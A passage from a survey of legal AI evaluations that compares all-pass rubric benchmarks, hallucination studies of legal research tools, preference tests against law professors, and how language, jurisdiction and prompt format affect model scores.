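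Every model did worse on the 116 questions that required it to reconcile conflicting or overlapping sources of law. On those questions, 20.4% of answers passed, compared with 29.9% on the rest. They had slightly fewer rubric criteria than the others (9.0 against 9.5 on average), so longer rubrics don't explain the gap.

Drozdov and colleagues checked this with a regression that also takes into account the number of sources and the area of law. They report the result as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of passing in the two groups:

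$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{0.204 / 0.796}{0.299 / 0.701} \approx 0.60$$

With the controls, the ratio rises to 0.68, where 1 would mean no difference, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.96. So the penalty is probably real, but its size could be anywhere from very small to quite large.

"Conflict" is a slightly misleading label for these questions, because 25.6% of answers passed on the 25 questions about resolving conflicting precedents, close to the overall average of 27.2%. Pass rates were lower on questions where several legal regimes interact (21.4%), where the answer compares jurisdictions (21.5%) or where courts disagree with each other (17.9%). These groups are small and overlap, so the differences between them could be noise.

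More surprisingly, the models did about as well as usual (28.7%) when the answer depended on whether a rule was still valid, where one might expect more errors from relying on overruled cases. The test may make this easier than real research does, because its questions on changing law specify the date for which the model must answer, and that date is a hint to check for changes.

Scores also differed between areas of law. On average, the models fully passed 44.2% of the time on health law, 32.2% on administrative and regulatory law, and 14.9% on family law, with most other areas in the low to mid twenties. No model passed more than 24.4% of the family law questions. There were only 58 health questions and 45 family questions, but sampling error can't explain a gap this large, since the standard error is roughly four points for each area, even allowing for all 13 models having answered the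 same questions. It is harder to tell whether family law itself is difficult for models or its questions just had longer rubrics, because Drozdov and colleagues included the area of law in their regression but don't report the adjusted differences between areas.

### More searching doesn't mean better answers

Neither the number of tool calls nor the cost per question was a good guide to the all-pass score. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 29 tool calls and a cost of $2.97 per question. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5%, while GPT-5.5 cost $7.34 per question.

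How the models searched seems to matter more. Claude Opus 4.8 ran eight or nine searches each of court opinions and the web, while Kimi K2.6 ran 86 web searches per question. On the trailer question, Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and met all 12 criteria, but it failed because it cited no authority. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 calls and cited eight authorities correctly, but it missed one criterion and also failed. The five models with a full score made between 37 and 45 calls.

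These results compare different models, so they don't show that a given model would do just as well with fewer searches. A weak model may search more because it can't find what it needs.

Longer answers tended to score higher. The correlation between a model's average answer length and its all-pass rank was about 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote around 2,320 words per answer, more than four times the length of the attorneys' reference answers. Drozdov and colleagues think this mostly reflects general ability, and GPT-5.5 came second with only about 990 words. But no criterion in the rubric deducts points, so a model can add material at almost no risk as long as its links work, even though a busy lawyer might well prefer a shorter answer.

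A question-by-question comparison confirms that Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude Opus 4.8 failed. The third-placed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was clearly better than the fourth, GLM-5.2.

### Why the same models score far lower on Harvey's benchmark

Harvey LAB, short for Legal Agent Benchmark, also uses all-pass grading, but the model works from a client's file instead of researching an open question. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes an example in which a company is buying a software firm for $458 million. The model has to read eight important contracts and several other documents, find every clause that gives the other party to the contract rights if the firm changes hands, and write the deal team and the board a memo on the risks.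 The rubric's 57 criteria cover nine legal issues planted in the documents.

Legal Agent Benchmark is difficult more because models must not miss anything in the file than because they must find the law. Harvey published the benchmark's first scores in May 2026, in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 7.1%. Three of the other models also appear in Legal Research Bench.

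| Model | Legal Research Bench, all-pass | Harvey's benchmark, all-pass, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 0.8% |

All three models scored far lower on Harvey's tasks, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places in the ranking. A typical Harvey rubric is about six times as long, so we would expect lower scores even if each criterion were equally easy to meet. A reader who saw only GPT-5.5's two scores might suspect a mistake in one of the tests.

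By November 2026, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Argon in first place, with 27.08% of tasks fully passed. It met 96.30% of the criteria, so on a rubric of 57 criteria it would miss about two. Near the top, small differences in the share of criteria met lead to large differences in the share of tasks fully passed. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the criteria, less than two points fewer, but fully passed only 16.25% of tasks.

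Vals AI also changed the software around the models, so the rise from 7.1% to 27.08% may not be due entirely to better models. For instance, a run no longer fails when a model's working material is longer than the model can handle.

Strict grading also makes a benchmark's scores very sensitive to errors in its criteria. Harvey's private set of 120 tasks had 17 criteria that no model could have met, which Harvey removed before this version. If each was in a different task, a perfect model would have scored 86%. When an all-pass score is very low, it helps to know whether anyone has shown that a full pass is possible, for example by having a lawyer do the task.

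Grupen and colleagues also found that agents that checked their draft and then changed it scored 1.5 points higher on average, while those that made five or more tool calls at once scored 0.5 points lower. The 1.5-point difference is large, given that the best model scored 7.1%. But the agents weren't randomly assigned to work in these ways, so better models may just be more likely to revise.

### Partial credit with penalties

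Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, took another approach. Their 500 legal questions resemble what clients and lawyers type into a chatbot, and about half come from the perspective of someone without expertise. The median rubric has 17 criteria, with weights from −10 to +10. The negative ones describe things that a good answer shouldn't contain, such as a discussion of a tax provision that has nothing to do with the question. The score for one answer is

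$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the answer fits its description and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the positive weights add up to 50. An answer that earns 35 of them would score 0.70, but if it also contains a mistake with a weight of −10, it scores 0.50. The weighted pass in Legal Research Bench has no such penalties, so an 0.50 here and a weighted pass of 50% don't mean the same thing.

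The best legal score was 0.50 on the full set and 0.37 on a "hard" subset. That subset consists of the 250 questions on which the tested models did worst on average, so low scores on it partly reflect how the questions were chosen. Scale AI, the company behind the test, now ranks Muse Spark 1.3 first on its *PRBench Legal* leaderboard, with 61.23 out of 100. GPT-5 Pro, the best legal model in the original paper, has 49.89 there, which matches its score on the full set. The best score has therefore risen by about 11 points, not the 24 suggested by comparing 61 with the better-known 37 from the hard subset.

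Web search helped only some of the models in this test. On the hard legal questions, it raised o3's score from 0.352 to 0.398 and Grok 4 Fast's from 0.325 to 0.374. GPT-5's score barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.297 to 0.255 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.294 to 0.281. Akyürek and colleagues think the models that got worse relied too much on the search results instead of giving a coherent answer. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

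This is more consistent with the results from Legal Research Bench than it appears. Akyürek and colleagues wrote questions that a model could answer by reasoning alone, while Drozdov and colleagues wrote questions that require citing particular authorities. Search helps a lot when the answer depends on something the model can't supply or cite from memory.

### A hallucination rate is not an error rate

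Companies that sell legal research software have long promoted retrieval as a solution to false answers. Their tools fetch documents from a legal database and pass them to a language model with the user's question. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such products on 202 questions in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They publicly registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose ones they had already seen the tools get wrong.

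They sorted the answers into three groups:

- An accurate answer is correct and cites sources that support it.
- An incomplete answer is a refusal, or a correct answer that cites nothing for its main points.
- A hallucinated answer contains a false statement, or cites a source that doesn't support what the answer says.

The last column of the table is calculated from the others. It leaves out the incomplete answers.

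| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate, but Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Ask Practical Law AI only 20%. Ask Practical Law AI often gave no usable answer, probably because it searches only practice guides and not the case law itself. Its hallucination rate stayed low because these responses don't count as hallucinations.

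The two rates can differ in the other direction too. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is right but cites a case that doesn't support it, whereas a multiple-choice test would mark it correct. Their definition is also much broader than the one some vendors use. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which can be true as long as every link leads to a real document. In one answer, Lexis+ AI wrongly described a California ruling on vehicle searches as good law and gave a working link to the case that had overturned it.

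Length matters as well, because one false statement is enough to spoil an answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219. If Lexis+ AI wrote answers as long as Westlaw's and made mistakes at the same rate per word, its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to roughly

$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^{350/219} \approx 26\%$$

which is about half of the difference between the two products. This is a rough estimate, since mistakes aren't spread evenly through a text. Still, a tool can lower its hallucination rate just by writing less, whereas in Legal Research Bench a short answer is more likely to leave out something that the rubric requires.

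For the same reason, the 65% for Lexis+ AI doesn't show that it was better at legal research than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 42.9%. Magesh and colleagues counted partly correct answers as correct if they contained nothing false, whereas all-pass grading fails those answers. But an answer could meet every criterion in Legal Research Bench and still contain a false statement on a side issue that the rubric doesn't mention.

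Magesh and colleagues also ran GPT-4 without retrieval, and it hallucinated more often than the three products. This suggests retrieval helps but doesn't prove it, because the vendors don't fully disclose which models they use or how they use them.

The figures of 17% to 33% also date from 2024 and describe software that has since been replaced, so they don't measure the accuracy of current tools. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that LexisNexis released its newer product, Protégé, in January 2025, and that Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, released CoCounsel in August 2025. According to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, a US appeals court found errors in April 2026 in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. One brief doesn't show how often the newer products lead to errors. Drozdov and colleagues' results don't show this either,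 because their agents used general web search and a public database of court opinions instead of a commercial product.

### Being preferred and being fully correct

Law professors preferred AI answers to those of their colleagues about 75% of the time in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026). The 16 professors in the study teach contract law from the same textbook. They wrote questions of the kind that first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40 of them. Each professor then answered ten questions they had not written, and two AI systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM is a Google product that largely runs on the same model and had access to the textbook.

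The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and picked the one they would rather give to a student. They had to choose even when the two seemed equally good. Over 2,918 comparisons, Gemini beat the professors' answers 75.92% of the time and NotebookLM beat them 74.75% of the time. All 16 professors chose the AI answers more than half the time.

Style doesn't fully explain the result. Of the text features that Salinas and colleagues measured, only length was associated with winning more often, and the AI answers still did better than all these features together would predict. The professors also agreed with each other more than a shared preference for AI answers would explain. However, they were a selected group. Sixteen of the 60 professors invited took part, and they came disproportionately from highly ranked law schools.

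The result is compatible with the low all-pass scores because a preference is relative. Suppose a complete answer has to meet nine criteria, and one answer meets eight while another meets six. A judge who prefers the more complete answer will always choose the first, giving it a win rate of 100%, but both answers have an all-pass score of zero because neither meets all nine criteria.

The standard model for turning such comparisons into a ranking, which Salinas and colleagues also use, has the same property. It gives each author $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

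$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The win rate depends only on the difference between the two strengths, so it would not change if every answer in the study became better or worse by the same amount. A win rate of 75% can therefore occur when both answers are good or when both are bad.

Comparing answers in pairs can rank them more accurately than scoring them with a rubric. Nagl cites a study in which attorneys judged answers written at three levels of quality, and pairwise comparisons recovered the order better than rubric scores did. But these comparisons show only which answer is better, not whether it is good enough for a lawyer to use.

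The conditions also favored the models. The professors were supposed to spend no more than about three minutes writing an answer and to do no research. With more time and a law library, they might have done much better against Gemini. A typical answer was about 90 words long and didn't have to cite anything. The questions covered the basics of contract law, which many textbooks and websites explain. In Legal Research Bench, by contrast, the reference answers are about six times as long and depend on particular statutes and cases.

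Access to the textbook didn't help in this setting. NotebookLM won about 40% of its direct comparisons with plain Gemini, and 42% when the textbook contained the answer. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini had already learned the material, and that long chapters may have made the relevant passages harder for NotebookLM to use. The two systems differ in other ways, so the textbook may not explain the result.

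The study also includes one absolute measure. The professors could flag any answer as harmful to a student's learning, and they flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of their colleagues'. For individual professors, the rate ranged from 1% to almost 40%. The low rate for AI answers is decent evidence that they contained few glaring mistakes, since the professors knew the subject well. But 3.5% isn't an error rate, because flagging was optional and nobody checked the answers line by line.

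The gap between the two kinds of result is clearest for Claude Opus 4.7. When Salinas and colleagues used a language model to judge more systems, Opus 4.7 came first, well ahead of the professors. That same month, it also came first on Harvey's benchmark, although 93% of its work failed. We still lack a test that grades lawyers and models against the same strict rubric, with the same time and sources. The professors' study has a human baseline but no fixed standard. Drozdov and colleagues grade against a fixed standard but report no score for attorneys. Without that score, we can't tell whether 42.9% is well below what a competent lawyer achieves in an hour or close to it.

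## Area of law, country and language

Most of the scores in the previous section come from English-language questions about US law. When a model scores lower elsewhere, researchers often attribute this to the "domain", a word that covers the area of law (such as tenancy or tax), the legal system (such as Swiss or Korean law), and the language of the question and sources. A German exam question on Swiss tenancy law differs from an English question on US contract law in all three, so a gap between their scores doesn't show which one matters.

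### Why a model might do worse elsewhere

The usual explanation for lower accuracy in some areas of law, countries and languages is a lack of training text. Training data contains far more text about a rule that thousands of web pages discuss than about one that appears in a handful of decisions, so models should be less accurate on questions about small countries, obscure areas of law and lower courts. They may also process a language less well if little of their training text was in that language.

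Law also differs between places and changes over time. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) argues that an authority supports a legal claim only if it exists, applies in the relevant jurisdiction, is current, has the status the model gives it and supports what the model says. A model can recall a real statute correctly and still be wrong, because the statute belongs to a neighbouring state or has since changed. More training text may not help if most of it describes the old rule. *KoLEG* (Seo, Jung and colleagues) notes that Korean law changes often and that retraining models each time is impractical.

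Translating a question can also change its correct answer, because many legal terms have no exact equivalent. For example, English law requires "consideration" for most contracts, but German law does not.

Legal systems also differ in how answers are set out. German law students solve a case by stating the question, defining the legal term, applying the definition to the facts and giving the result, in that order. *BenGER* (2026) tests models on this kind of writing and describes LegalBench as mostly short-form tasks. Comparing scores from the two therefore largely means comparing essays with yes-or-no questions.

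Putting the law in the prompt can help distinguish between these explanations. This should close the gap if the model doesn't know the law, but not if it reads the language poorly.

### American court cases from memory

The best-known figures on legal hallucination come from Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts and asked four models about them, without search tools. The 14 types of question ranged from whether a case exists to what its central holding is. ChatGPT 4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. An earlier abstract of the paper gives a range of 69% to 88%, with 69% for ChatGPT 3.5, so people cite both that range and 58% to 88%.

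For nine types of question, the researchers compared the models' answers with existing databases. For the other five, which had no reference label, they asked each model twice and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. At least one of two contradictory answers must be false, but this check misses false answers that a model repeats, so these rates are lower bounds. The table shows GPT-4's hallucination rates at each level. The prompts contained three solved examples, except in the last row, where they contained none and only 100 cases per level were tested.

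| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| What is the citation? | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 82.8% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45.2% | 49.8% | not asked |
| What is the central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

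When Dahl and colleagues pooled the questions that had a known answer, hallucinations were rarest for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts. The question in the first row of the table contributes a lot to this pattern. It gets harder at each lower level of court, regardless of the model's legal knowledge, because the citation in the prompt reveals the level and there is one Supreme Court but 13 appeals courts and 94 district courts.

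Five other questions, asked with solved examples, covered cases from all three court levels. Averaged over those questions, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 still hallucinated three to nine percentage points more often about appeals cases than about Supreme Court cases, but no more often about district cases than about appeals cases. GPT-4 hallucinated less often about district cases (58%) than about Supreme Court cases (67%). The difference between the Supreme Court and the lower courts is therefore partly real, but the difference between appeals and district courts comes almost entirely from a question with more possible answers.

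As in Magesh and colleagues' test, a declined answer doesn't count as a hallucination. When GPT-3.5 was asked to quote from a district court case with no solved examples in the prompt, its hallucination rate was 0.0%, almost certainly because it declined to answer. With three solved examples, the rate was 100%.

Hallucination rates varied less by location than by court level. Among appeals cases since 1982, they ranged from roughly 68% to 76% across the regional circuits. The models did best in the circuits that include California and New York, and worse in those in the middle of the country. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so a court's influence alone doesn't predict how accurately a model answers questions about its cases.

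Comparisons among Supreme Court cases give better evidence for the training-text explanation, because the country, language and questions stay the same. The models hallucinated less on more prominent cases, with prominence measured by how central a case is in the citation network. For three of the four models, the hallucination rate fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. The models did best on cases from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest cases. Later courts and commentators have had little time to discuss new cases, so a model may be more accurate on the law of some years ago than on current law.

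These rates are for models from 2023, and later models do much better on comparable questions. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Gemini 3.8 Flash usually picked the right holding from the citation alone, though picking a holding is easier than stating one. AI systems with sources to consult were more accurate than lawyers in a Vals AI test of legal research, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), but the three largest legal research platforms didn't take part. Neither test repeats Dahl and colleagues' questions, so neither gives an updated hallucination rate to compare with the 58%.

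### Law exams in English and German

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,537 questions from 340 exams at the University of Zurich's law faculty. The questions are in English or German and cover Swiss, international and general legal topics. All groups of models did better on the English questions than the German ones, and better on international or general topics than on Swiss law.

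The lower scores in German may not be due to the language itself, because the English and German questions come from different exams. Fan and colleagues did not translate the questions because translation could have changed their meaning. English-language courses at a Swiss university probably also deal with international law more often, so language and legal system overlap, and Fan and colleagues report results by language and by legal system separately. Grading is a less likely cause, because language models graded the open questions and their scores tracked those of human experts about equally well in both languages.

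*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini on LEXam and on several datasets that have versions of the same texts in many languages. Every row of the table except the last gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Task | Items in each language | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of EU laws (F1) | official translations | 0.21 | 0.18 (Bulgarian) to 0.21 (French, Swedish) |
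| Key phrases for EU judgments (1 to 5) | official translations | 3.77 | 3.32 (Greek) to 3.79 (Maltese) |
| Does one everyday sentence follow from another? (accuracy) | translations | 73% | 56% (Thai) to 73% (Spanish) |
| LEXam, four options (accuracy) | different questions | 48% | 40% (German) |
| LEXam, four options, Gemini 2.5 Flash (accuracy) | different questions | 74% | 51% (German) |

On the translated EU texts, the model did about as well in Maltese as in English, although far less text exists in Maltese. The prompt contained the document, so the model needed to read the language but not to know much law. The F1 scores are weak evidence, however, because each law can have several of 567 possible topics, and the model scored so low in English that it had little room to do worse in Bulgarian.

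The results on everyday sentences show that language alone can affect accuracy. Accuracy was 17 points lower in Thai than in English on the same items. A much smaller model, LLaMA 3.2-3B, scored 52% in English, 41% in Spanish and 34% in Thai, where guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Ioannou and colleagues found that models tended to do better in languages whose grammar resembles that of English. Such languages often also have more training text, so grammar may not be the reason.

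With 500 questions per language, the 23-point gap on LEXam is far too large to be noise. From Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.5, the gap grew from 8 to 23 points on multiple-choice questions, while on open questions it shrank from 0.94 to 0.52 on a five-point scale. If German were the main obstacle, one would expect both gaps to move in the same direction. Differences between the questions in the two languages, or a lack of knowledge of Swiss law, seem at least as likely to explain the multiple-choice gap.

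The choice of metric can also make a model seem worse in one language than another. When LLaMA 3.1-8B summarised EU laws, its score on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, was 0.18 in English and 0.05 in Greek. On a measure of similarity in meaning, Greek had the highest score of all the languages tested. Each language had only 25 documents, so neither ranking is reliable. Still, a large gap in word overlap alone is weak evidence that a model can't handle a language.

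### Missing knowledge or weak reasoning

A low score on foreign law could mean that the model doesn't know the law or that it can't apply it. Oh, Hwang and On (2025) designed the test in *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* to distinguish these two causes. It pairs each question with the court decisions a model needs to answer it. The test has 283 multiple-choice questions with 1,103 decisions, and 169 essay questions with 550 decisions and 2,739 rubric criteria.

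Researchers can run each question with and without the decisions. If $a_0$ is the accuracy without them and $a_1$ the accuracy with them, the total error splits into two parts:

$$1 - a_0 = (a_1 - a_0) + (1 - a_1)$$

The error caused by missing legal knowledge is the part that disappears when the model is given the relevant decisions. If a model scores 60% without the decisions and 75% with them, missing knowledge accounts for 15 points of its 40-point error, and better reasoning might recover some of the remaining 25.

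The split is more informative than a single score, but it isn't perfect. Giving the model the right four decisions also reveals which issues matter, and identifying those is part of legal reasoning, so the first part may overstate the effect of missing knowledge. The second part includes wrong labels and gaps in the model's knowledge of statutes that the decisions don't explain.

Results from China suggest that accuracy depends both on recalling the law and on recognising when it applies. *CLaw* (2025) found a strong correlation between how accurately models recall Chinese statutes and how well they reason about cases. Yet Doubao-1.5-Pro, which recalled statutes well, often failed to find the articles that applied to a case, and did worse at this than models that recalled less.

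Models also have to know whether a rule still applies. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tested this for Korean law. It also tested whether models notice that a case lacks necessary information and whether they understand why courts have changed their judgments. Even recent models scored low on all three. In Legal Research Bench, models did no worse than usual on questions about whether a rule still applies, but they had search tools and a date as a hint. The gap between the two results may therefore be due more to access to sources than to differences between Korean and US law.

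An older Korean paper, *Developing a Pragmatic Benchmark for Assessing Korean Legal Language Understanding*, compares models working from memory with models that can search a collection of Korean statutes and precedents. Letting models search is closer to real work than giving them the right decisions, but it separates knowledge from reasoning less well, because a model can fail by not finding the rule.

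### Local law and local services

Singapore is a useful test of local law because its courts work in English and its law draws on English common law, so both the language and the legal tradition should be familiar to a model. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) presents SG-LegalClarify, which Scale AI developed with a Singapore government agency. Lawyers wrote 1,100 questions, and 19 models answered them with and without web search.

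Without search, the models met 53.8% of the mandatory criteria on average, and the best met 69.8%. With search, the average rose to 63.0% and the best to 77.8%. Search removed about a fifth of the average shortfall. Even with search, the models met only 56.5% of the criteria on recalling the right rule. Many of them evidently still didn't find or use Singapore's law, so weak reasoning doesn't explain all of the remaining shortfall.

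But these scores don't measure how much being tested on Singapore law lowers accuracy either. Of the 1,100 questions, 760 also have a version that leaves out facts the answer depends on, such as how fast a driver was going. These incomplete versions make up 41% of the test. Without search, the models asked no clarifying question in about 39% of them. A model that asks too little would lose points in the same way on a US test built like this. The missing facts don't explain all the errors, though. With search, in conversations where a model had asked about every missing fact, it reached the right conclusion only 55.6% of the time.

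An evaluation by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures shows the effect of local knowledge more clearly, because the same models both explained the law and referred people to services. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports the results from November 2026. The evaluation tested 23 models on 252 simulated conversations with people who had civil legal problems in six US states. The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria when explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% when naming a specific service, such as a legal-aid office or a court's help centre.

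The best score for referrals was 28 points below the worst score for explanations. All the models could search the web, so a simple lack of training text is unlikely to explain the gap. Much of what a tenant needs to know about eviction is similar across a state, but the right legal-aid office can depend on the county. For 21 of the systems, at least 70% of the final answers included national directories. The experts warned that a directory may leave users to work out which listed programme serves their area.

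Locality may not explain all of the gap, because a referral has to name a particular organisation, whereas a model can explain a rule acceptably in many ways. A fairer test would also ask for something equally specific that isn't local, such as the right federal form. Still, readers can't see this weakness in an overall score. The leading model, Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 76.37%, but readers can't tell from that figure whether it would send a tenant to the right office.

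### Comparing like with like

Changing only the answer format can lower a score by more than any language gap described above. Fan and colleagues took 385 LEXam questions, each with five statements to judge, and varied only the number of answer options. Each option lists a possible combination of correct statements. The table shows three of the seven models they tested.

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
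|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 33 points when the number of answer options rose from four to 32, although the law, the language and the statements stayed the same. Five statements that are each right or wrong allow $2^5 = 32$ combinations, so with 32 options the model has to judge all five correctly. If its mistakes were independent, an accuracy of 35.6% would mean that it judged about 81% of single statements correctly, because $0.813^5 \approx 0.356$. With four options, it can often eliminate the wrong combinations without being sure of every statement. Much the same knowledge of Swiss law could therefore give a reported accuracy of 81% on single statements, 69% with four options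 or 36% with 32.

The question format can change which area of law looks more difficult. On LEXam, models scored higher on public law than on private law when the questions were open, but lower when they were multiple-choice with 16 options. Averages by area, such as the low pass rates for family law in Legal Research Bench, therefore don't reliably show which areas models know best unless another test with different questions gives similar results.

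Scores also differ widely within the same country and language. Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, a set of 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law, with 75.44% in October 2026. The same model scored 88.51% on *LegalBench*, which also mostly covers US law in English. Immigration law may well be harder, but the tests also differ in format. Immigration Bench grades answers with experts' rubrics, while most LegalBench tasks require a yes or no about a text in the prompt.

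The strongest evidence that domain affects accuracy comes from comparisons that use similar questions. Models answered questions about famous Supreme Court cases more accurately than questions about obscure ones, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better at interpreting everyday sentences in English than in Thai. On translated EU documents, the differences between languages were mostly small. The larger gaps, between English and German exams or between levels of court, are at least partly due to differences in the questions or the number of possible answers.

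A paper that attributes a low score to a country or language should state whether the items are translations or separate questions, and how many answer options each has. It should also report the score when the model is given the relevant law. If the only evidence is a high score on an English benchmark and a low one on a local benchmark, almost any difference between the two tests could explain the gap.

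## Prompt wording, examples and step-by-step reasoning

Two evaluations of the same model on the same questions can produce different scores because their prompts differ. The effect can be more than ten points for small open models and close to zero for models that reason before they answer. But prompts can affect strong models too. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 25 points lower with a more careful prompt.

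### One question as four prompts

Suppose a model has to label this sentence, adapted from the guidelines for *LAMUS*: "The appellant's only complaint is that the evidence doesn't support the conviction." The right label is "issue", because the court has to decide whether the complaint is justified.

| Prompt | What the model reads along with the sentence |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | "Label the sentence as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. An issue is a legal question that the court must resolve." |
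| Few-shot | The same text and some solved examples, such as "The officer found a knife in the car. Label: fact" |
| Chain-of-thought | The same text and "First explain which words point to which category. Then give the label." |
| With the annotators' guidelines | The same text and "Many issue sentences also read like facts. If the sentence raises a question for the court, label it as an issue." |

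A zero-shot prompt gives the model no examples of where a fact ends and an issue begins. The model may well label an appellant's complaint as a fact rather than an issue, since it is also a fact that the appellant made the complaint. Solved examples show the model the answer format and perhaps where the boundary lies, but the model may also pick up accidental features of the examples, such as how often each label occurs.

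In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Because a model generates each word from the words before it, written reasoning can only affect a label that comes after it. Including the annotation guidelines in the prompt gives the model the tie-breaking rules that the human annotators followed. This makes the comparison with the annotators fairer, but the score may then overstate the accuracy a lawyer would get by asking a chatbot the question alone.

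### When solved examples lower accuracy

*LAMUS* compared these methods, except the guidelines, on 647 sentences from Texas criminal appeals. The dataset also contains 2.9 million sentences from US Supreme Court opinions, which a model labelled after the comparison. The table shows how LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, performed with different numbers of solved examples.

| Solved examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
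|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.2% | 65.1% | 66.2% | 64.9% | 65.5% | 60.4% | 59.0% | 53.9% |

With up to 40 examples, accuracy stays within 2.3 points of the zero-shot result. The paper describes this as part of a steady decline, but a difference that small could be noise on a test of this size. The drop is much clearer with 60 or more examples, where the model did worse than the 62.0% it would have scored by always answering "fact", since 401 of the 647 sentences are facts.

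The researchers suggest that the examples were too generic, while the test sentences used the particular language of Texas criminal courts. The mix of labels may also have mattered. Each group of five examples covered five different categories, so facts apparently made up about a fifth of the examples but 62% of the test. A model that matched the proportions in the examples would label too few sentences as facts. It might also find more of the rare categories, but the paper doesn't show whether this happened because it reports only accuracy for the prompting tests. Examples can mislead a much stronger model too. GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to nearly every question about promises not to sue until researchers removed the solved examples.

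The layout of the prompt mattered as much as the number of examples. Given five examples, LLaMA-3-8B scored 50.5% with the original template and 65.1% with a standardised one. SaulLM-54B, a larger model with legal training, scored 67.4% without examples, 54.4% with one, 66.3% with three, 59.5% with four and 67.7% with five. Comparing the score without examples to just one of the others could therefore suggest either that examples greatly reduce accuracy or that they make no difference.

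In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), models analysed Chinese insider-trading cases, and giving them one solved case as an example moderately improved both the coverage and the quality of their analyses. Each reference analysis contains about 43 separate items, such as dates, amounts and what the trader knew, and a solved case shows the model what to include. An example adds less when the task is labelling sentences, because the model already has the full list of possible answers.

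### When step-by-step reasoning helps

*LAMUS* also reports the highest accuracy from prompting alone, 75.9%, for LLaMA-3-8B with chain-of-thought.

| Model | Parameters | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 8 billion | 65.4% | 45.7% | 75.9% |
| SaulLM-54B | 54 billion | 67.4% | 64.8% | 72.8% |
| law-LLM | 7 billion | 60.1% | 31.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 7 billion | 56.1% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
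| SaulLM-7B | 7 billion | 52.1% | 21.6% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | undisclosed | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

The researchers conclude that a model needs at least 8 billion parameters to benefit. The evidence for this threshold is weak, because LLaMA-3-8B is barely larger than the three models that got worse. A more likely explanation, which the paper also mentions, is that LLaMA-3-8B follows structured instructions better.

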